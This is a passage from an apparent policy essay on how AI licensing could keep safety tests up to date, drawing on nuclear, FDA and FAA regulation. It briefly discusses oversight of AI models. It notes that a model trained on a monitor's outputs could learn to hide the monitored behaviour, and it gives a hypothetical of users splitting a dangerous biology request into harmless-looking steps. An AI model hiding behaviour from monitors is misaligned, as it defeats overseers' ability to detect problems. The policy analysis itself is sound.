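Zhu's evidence is more worrying because it suggests that some commitments are getting weaker without much notice. The companies' own accounts of their revisions failed to identify 64 percent of the material changes under a strict standard, and 30 percent under a lenient one. The AI company xAI published no account of any of its four revisions. A binding rule would have prevented some of this weakening, since a company can't rewrite a licence condition on its own, but it would also have kept some outdated tests in use.

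Even without a formal licence, developers might not be free to choose their own methods, because the White House can still put informal pressure on releases. In October 2026 the White House and several leading AI companies published a voluntary document meant to lead to a self-regulation standard for frontier AI. In *The Joint Commitment on Frontier AI Is an Innovative Solution*, Londoño (2026) calls it a positive step in many ways. Companies could update such a standard much faster than the NRC updated Appendix K, but they could also weaken it just as quickly.

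## Licence designs that let safety methods improve

Regulators of nuclear power, medicine and aviation have tried to keep their requirements binding while still letting safety methods change. They usually set what a company must achieve and make it easier to change the method. Their remedies address different causes of stagnation and fail in different ways.

### Principles first, rules later

Safety methods can start to freeze when officials write a test into the rules before anyone knows which tests are good. Schuett and colleagues propose that the law begin with broad duties, such as keeping risk at an acceptable level, and that officials add specific rules as they learn which practices work. Developers would decide how to comply, and the regulator would judge whether they had done enough, perhaps with some of its staff working permanently in the developers' offices.

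Some duties could become specific sooner than others. Schuett and colleagues think officials could already list the kinds of information a developer must report about a model, but that requirements on training data should stay general for now because nobody fully understands the risks a dataset can pose.

American reactor regulation began with detailed rules, and many companies kept to them even after the NRC offered alternatives. Starting with principles avoids that problem, but officials still have to decide when to turn a practice into a rule. A test is a reasonable candidate once it has worked for three years and outsiders can repeat it.

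The weakest assumption that Schuett and colleagues list for their plan is that regulators can judge a company's practices more easily than they can write detailed rules. If official reviewers disagree as much as the experts in the TASTE study did, the meaning of "acceptable risk" will depend on which reviewer handles the case.

Schuett and colleagues accept that more rules might be better if good safety measures already existed, if people outside the companies could improve them as well as the companies could, and if legal certainty were a main goal. Good measures probably already exist for governance duties such as internal audit.

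### Britain's safety cases

Britain has relied on broad duties to regulate nuclear safety for decades. A plant's operator writes a safety case before each main stage of the plant's life, from construction to decommissioning, and updates it after significant changes. The Office for Nuclear Regulation (ONR) judges the safety case against published principles and generally does not prescribe the design.

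ONR oversees design changes in a similar way. ONR's *Hinkley Point C* (2026) reports on a June inspection at a plant under construction in Somerset, where inspectors examined the company's own process for identifying, tracking and carrying out changes and rated it green. At Vogtle, by contrast, even a mismatch in the steel reinforcement required a licence amendment.

Hinkley Point C has been expensive despite flexible rules. In January 2024 its developer, a subsidiary of the French utility EDF, announced higher costs and further delays. The developer said it had made 7,000 design changes to meet British regulations, which left the plant with 35 percent more steel and 25 percent more concrete than the French plant it was based on.

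ONR (2024) investigated this claim and could not identify all 7,000 changes. It believes about 5,000 came during basic design between 2014 and 2018, and another 2,000 at the start of detailed design in 2019. Only 7 percent of the detailed design changes, or about 140 if the total was 2,000, were of the most significant type. That type also includes changes with a large effect on cost or schedule, so only some of the 140 concerned nuclear safety. The reactor's designers had proposed 82 changes before the site had a licence, partly because of ONR's questions and partly because of experience with other plants of the same type. ONR's *Hinkley Point C project update* (2024) attributes later changes to several causes, including the lessons of the 2011 Fukushima accident.

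Some of these changes clearly made the reactor safer. In the design first proposed for Britain, the control and safety systems all ran on software, using two technologies that the same company had originally developed, so one hidden error could have affected both. Regulators in other countries raised similar objections. The designers also added a short length of straight pipe to the cooling circuit, which reduced the number of welds that inspectors could not fully examine. A regulator with broad powers can ask for improvements like these even if no rule mentions them.

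ONR had an interest in defending its own record, and it acknowledged that the changes took more effort than the designers expected. It also could not make a like-for-like comparison with the French plant. The 7,000 figure is therefore a poor measure of what regulation cost, but ONR's review does not show that the cost was small.

*Nuclear Regulatory Review 2025* (Fingleton, 2025) is much more critical. It reports the findings of a government taskforce, led by the economist John Fingleton, that called Britain the most expensive place in the world to build nuclear projects. The taskforce found that guidance meant to support judgement "has become prescriptive", and that companies rarely challenge the regulator because they fear delay or damage to their reputation. One company had rejected modular manufacturing methods that could have saved a lot of time and money, partly because it thought the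 regulator would not like them, though the regulator said nobody had asked.

If that account is accurate, a freeze can happen without any rule. The government had asked the taskforce for ways to speed up nuclear projects, and the taskforce did not publish the evidence behind its case studies, so outsiders cannot tell how common such incidents are. The taskforce also blamed the near-monopoly in much of the industry, which gives companies little reason to cut costs. AI companies compete much harder and would have more reason to ask, but a developer that needs approval for its next model may be reluctant to start an argument over its current one.

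British safety cases have also become so long and technical that companies and regulators outsource much of the work on them. Fingleton wants companies to write them for their own use again. The problem could easily be worse in AI, because developers can use a language model to produce thousands of pages of supporting argument at almost no cost.

The UK Government has accepted all 47 of the taskforce's recommendations in principle. According to Nuclear Engineering International's *UK overhauls nuclear regulation*, the government will immediately appoint one lead regulator for nuclear projects and expects to complete all the reforms by the end of 2027.

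### Tests with expiry dates

Guidance is easier to change than a rule, but the 1962 figures for radioactive releases lasted for decades because nobody had enough reason to replace them. An expiry date would force officials to reconsider each listed test, because the test would stop counting towards a licence after a set period unless they renewed it.

Nuclear regulators already use scheduled updates. For decades the NRC required plants to update their inspection programmes every ten years to match a recent edition of the mechanical engineers' code, and it did not treat these updates as backfits. British operators also review their plants against modern standards every ten years. Companies can plan for scheduled updates, and the regulator does not have to justify the cost of each one separately, but AI would need them far more often than every ten years.

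Winter and Bullock (2026), in *Radical Optionality*, give an example of how quickly a legal threshold can become outdated. SB 1047, a California bill that the governor vetoed in 2024, would have covered only models that cost more than $100 million to train. A few months later, the Chinese company DeepSeek released a leading reasoning model built on a base model whose final training run had apparently cost less than $6 million. That figure leaves out earlier research and experiments, so it exaggerates the fall in cost, but the legislature would still have needed a new law to lower the threshold. Winter and Bullock would let an agency write and update such definitions.

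More frequent reviews also reduce the time that a licence relies on an outdated test. Suppose a test stays sound for 12 months and the agency takes three months to replace it after noticing that it has failed. With yearly reviews, the agency notices the failure six months late on average, so the test is out of date for 9 of every 21 months, or 43 percent of the time. With quarterly reviews, the agency notices after six weeks on average, and the test is out of date for 4.5 of every 16.5 months, or 27 percent of the time.

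Frequent reviews can take staff away from designing better tests, as Anthropic found when it tested its models every three months. Retiring a test when a specific event occurs, such as leading models passing 90 percent of its tasks, would take less staff time. Winter and Bullock recommend "if-then" rules that take effect only when a stated condition is met, and rules could also be written to expire when such a condition is met.

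An agency may have no replacement ready when a required test expires. If licensing then stopped, developers couldn't release anything. If the requirement lapsed, officials who disliked it could abolish it by doing nothing. A better arrangement would keep the general duty in force and make each developer propose and defend its own test until the agency listed a new one. Officials might still renew an old test because that was less work, so they should have to publish evidence that it still works.

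### Changes approved in advance

The US Food and Drug Administration (FDA), which regulates medical devices, has dealt with a problem much like NuScale's. A company can keep improving a device that uses machine learning, but the approved version stays the same. In December 2022 Congress authorised the FDA to approve a "predetermined change control plan" along with a device. In the plan, the company describes the changes it expects to make, how it will develop and test them, and how they could affect risk. It can then make those changes without a new application for each one.

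The FDA tried the idea before Congress acted. In 2020 it authorised software that helps people take ultrasound images of the heart, and the manufacturer used such a plan for future changes.

An AI agency could approve a similar plan for a model. The plan might let the developer retrain the model to refuse dangerous requests more often, as long as its scores on certain tests did not fall by more than a stated amount. Some of these tests would be hidden from the developer. Changes outside the plan would need a separate review.

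Such plans suit a narrow device better than a general-purpose model. Software for heart scans has one main use, and doctors can check whether a new version takes better images. Carpenter and Ezell (2024) point out in *An FDA for AI?* that retraining an AI model or building it into a larger system can change its risks, which makes it hard to say when a modified model has become a new product.

A plan could avoid that question by setting limits on test results instead of listing kinds of change. But the tests also need to improve, and a plan could lock in the tests that were in use when it was approved. The developer should be free to add stricter tests at any time and need permission only to remove a test.

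### A lighter route for added safeguards

Owners of small aircraft have often gone without useful safety devices because full certification made the devices expensive. One example is the angle-of-attack indicator, which helps a pilot see that the wing is close to stalling. In 2016 the Federal Aviation Administration (FAA) created a simpler approval for safety equipment that its rules do not require. To qualify, a device must not interfere with or replace required equipment, and its failure must not create a serious hazard.

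The FAA's reasoning was sound, because a pilot with a fairly reliable stall warning is usually safer than one with none, and demanding near-perfect reliability can therefore leave people less safe. An AI licence could take a similar approach to a filter that blocks dangerous answers, an additional monitor or a tighter limit on how much one customer can use a model. Modest improvements of this kind can go unmade under the NRC's rules on plant changes and backfits.

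Officials would have to judge carefully whether a change only adds safety. The plate that came loose at Fermi 1 had been added for safety. A filter can block legitimate medical research, and a developer might train a model less carefully because it expects the filter to catch mistakes. If the developer also used a monitor's outputs to train the model, the model could learn to hide the behaviour the monitor is meant to detect. The lighter route should therefore cover only devices that a developer can remove without changing the model itself, and retraining should go through a change plan.

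### Competing evaluators

A single agency can hold back better methods by being slow. Gillian Hadfield and Jack Clark have proposed "regulatory markets", in which the government licenses competing private regulators. Dean Ball has proposed a related system of private governance. The FRONTIER Act's licensed auditors would be a limited version of the same idea. If one evaluator kept using an outdated test, another could take its place without waiting for a federal rule.

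Developers might choose the most lenient evaluator. Suppose each of five evaluators would reject a certain unsafe model 80 percent of the time, and their errors are independent. A developer's chance of getting at least one approval would rise from 20 percent with one evaluator to 67 percent (1 − 0.8⁵) if it could quietly try all five.

Esther Duflo and three other economists published an experiment on this problem in 2013. Factories in the Indian state of Gujarat chose and paid their own pollution auditors, who often reported emissions just below the legal limit when the true level was higher. For a randomly chosen group of factories, the economists assigned the auditors at random, paid them from a central fund and had others repeat some of their measurements. These auditors were 80 percent less likely to report falsely that a factory complied, and the factories polluted less.

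The experiment changed several things at once, so it does not show which mattered most. Smoke is also easier to measure again than deception by an AI model. An AI agency could check its evaluators by giving them test models with planted faults and seeing who found them, though real faults may be harder to find.

Winter and Bullock support well-designed schemes of this kind, but say that a competent government office must still license or supervise the evaluators. Competition could reduce the number of tests that officials run themselves, but officials would still need to be able to recognise a bad test.

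### Approval before training and release

Lawmakers could use most of these remedies without a licence, but a licence adds the power to refuse approval. Carpenter and Ezell define approval regulation as a system in which a regulator requires a company to run tests and uses the results to decide whether it may go ahead. They explain that the power to refuse gives the company a reason to test more than it otherwise would. Drug companies also expect to need many future approvals, so they have a strong reason to keep the regulator's trust. AI developers release new models often and would probably have a similar incentive.

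Drug regulation shows that methods can change under licensing. A 1906 law let the federal government remove bad drugs from sale but gave it no general power to refuse new ones. Review before sale began in the 1930s, and proof of effectiveness became a requirement in 1962. In some fields of medicine, the FDA now approves most or all new drugs based on early signs such as a shrinking tumour, without waiting to learn whether patients live longer. Researchers still disagree about whether the speed is worth the weaker evidence.

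The same history also shows the risk of granting approval while questions remain open. Carpenter and Ezell cite a study of drugs that the FDA approved in 2008. Five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of their 85 commitments to do further studies. Once a product is on sale, its maker has less reason to look for problems with it. If an AI agency approves a model on condition that the developer supplies more evidence later, the approval should lapse automatically unless the developer meets the deadline.

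Carpenter and Ezell doubt that frontier AI is ready for approval regulation. Drug regulators can count known harms, such as liver damage, in many patients, but nobody has equally good indicators of an AI catastrophe. Carpenter and Ezell think better testing and experience with lighter rules could eventually remove this obstacle.

Salvador's *Certified Safe* (2024) is more optimistic and describes a complete approval process, based on how the FAA certifies new types of aircraft. A developer planning a training run above a computing threshold would first need authorisation from an agency. It would submit details of the model, a timetable and estimates of how the model's capabilities would develop, and the agency would verify the developer's security. During training, the agency would list the requirements for release and the developer would plan experiments to meet each one. The developer would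 then run them on the finished model, and the agency would check the results. A successful model would receive a "deployment card" stating how the developer could release it and what safeguards it had to maintain.

This plan's best feature is that officials would write a new list for each model, so they could drop an outdated test without amending a regulation. But they would write the list before anyone had seen the finished model. Salvador also says that writing a complete list and designing reliable experiments to match it are among the plan's main unsolved problems.

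### One update under two licences

An example of a safety update shows how much these choices could matter. Suppose users of a released model find that it will help with a dangerous biology task if they split the request into innocent-looking steps. They make 1,000 attempts a day, and 200 succeed. Within two days the developer builds a filter that reads whole conversations and cuts the number of successful attempts to 40 a day. A week later it has also retrained the model, which cuts the number to 10 a day.

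A rigid licence specifies a test of 500 single requests, does not allow the score to get worse and requires approval for every change. A flexible licence requires the developer to keep the risk of misuse acceptably low, and includes an approved change plan and a lighter approval process for filters.

| | Rigid licence | Flexible licence |
|---|---|---|
| Filter | Developer applies on day 2 and gets approval 60 days later | Developer installs it on day 2 and notifies the agency |
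| Evidence that the filter works | The named test has no multi-step conversations, so it shows no benefit | Developer adds a multi-step test, which the agency can repeat |
| Retrained model | Failures on the named test rise from 2 to 4 in 500, so the agency must refuse | Four failures are within the plan's limit of 5, so the developer installs it on day 9 |
| Successful misuse over 62 days | 12,400 | 1,210 |

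The rise from two failures to four could easily be due to chance. The rigid licence would still bar the retrained model, because officials could not weigh that small increase against a much larger improvement elsewhere.

A flexible licence also has risks. Suppose one update in 20 creates a new weakness, and people exploit it 1,000 times a day for ten days before anyone notices. That would add an average of 500 cases of misuse per update, far fewer than the 11,190 that the flexible licence prevents in this example. But this comparison assumes that every case is equally harmful. If an update might help someone start a pandemic, one successful attempt could do more harm than thousands of lesser cases. A change plan should therefore exclude any update that might make a model more capable in the most dangerous fields.

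A developer could also describe a commercial upgrade as a safety improvement to avoid a full review. The agency would have to read the notification closely enough to notice, and have the power to reverse the update quickly.

### What flexibility costs

A company that works under broad principles depends heavily on the people who interpret them. Fingleton describes a case at Winfrith, an old reactor site in Dorset, where contractors had been removing asbestos for four years under an approved plan. After a change of regulators, the plan lost its approval, and the company that runs the site had to get an additional asbestos licence even though its contractor already held one. The dispute took 12 months and cost about £8.5 million, and the work went on as before. A large AI developer could survive a delay like this much more easily than a start-up.

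Broad duties are also harder to enforce. An agency can easily prove that a developer skipped a required test, but to punish one for taking an "unacceptable" risk, it has to win an argument about whether the risk was acceptable. The developer will usually have more information and more lawyers. Legislators can reduce this problem by writing specific rules for simple duties, such as reporting incidents, preserving test records and admitting inspectors. These duties need little interpretation, and fixed rules about them are unlikely to hold back better safety methods.

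Regular negotiation can let companies win over the officials who oversee them, which political scientists call regulatory capture. Salvador presents the FAA's process as a great success and notes that American commercial aviation had only two deaths after 2010. But the FAA certified the Boeing 737 MAX, which crashed in Indonesia in 2018 and in Ethiopia in 2019, killing 346 people. It had delegated much of the certification work to Boeing employees and did not fully understand the flight-control software involved in both crashes. An AI agency that relied on developers to explain their own tests would face the same danger.

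All of these designs need officials who can tell a better method from a merely convenient one. Carpenter and Ezell note that American agencies employed more than 60,000 bank examiners in 2022. AI oversight covers far fewer companies and would need far fewer people, but they would need unusual skills. Fingleton found that a shortage of experienced staff leads to overly cautious decisions. An agency without enough experts could therefore miss dangers and delay safe improvements.

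Winter and Bullock want governments to build this expertise before imposing heavy rules. They would begin with reports from developers, protection for whistleblowers, government testing and better security for model weights. They would also pay officials more and create a reserve of private experts for emergencies. Because AI might change society as much as the industrial revolution did, they would spend almost without limit on preparation. They oppose strict licensing now because governments find it hard to abandon a regulatory system once it exists.

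Winter and Bullock accept that stronger agencies might use their powers too readily, and rely on elected politicians to restrain them. A greater difficulty is knowing when to stop preparing and start regulating. They expect that moment to come if dangerous systems are close, but they give no measurable sign of it. Four months after their essay appeared in April 2026, OpenAI could not rule out that its next model had reached the highest level on the company's own scale of cyber danger.

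Hiring enough experts takes years, so a government that waits to license until it has hired them may have no binding rules when it needs them. If it starts licensing sooner, its reviewers may have to rely on what developers tell them. The current American budget makes this problem worse. If each expert cost $500,000 a year, the $15 million that Sexton reports for CAISI would pay for 30 people and leave nothing for computing.
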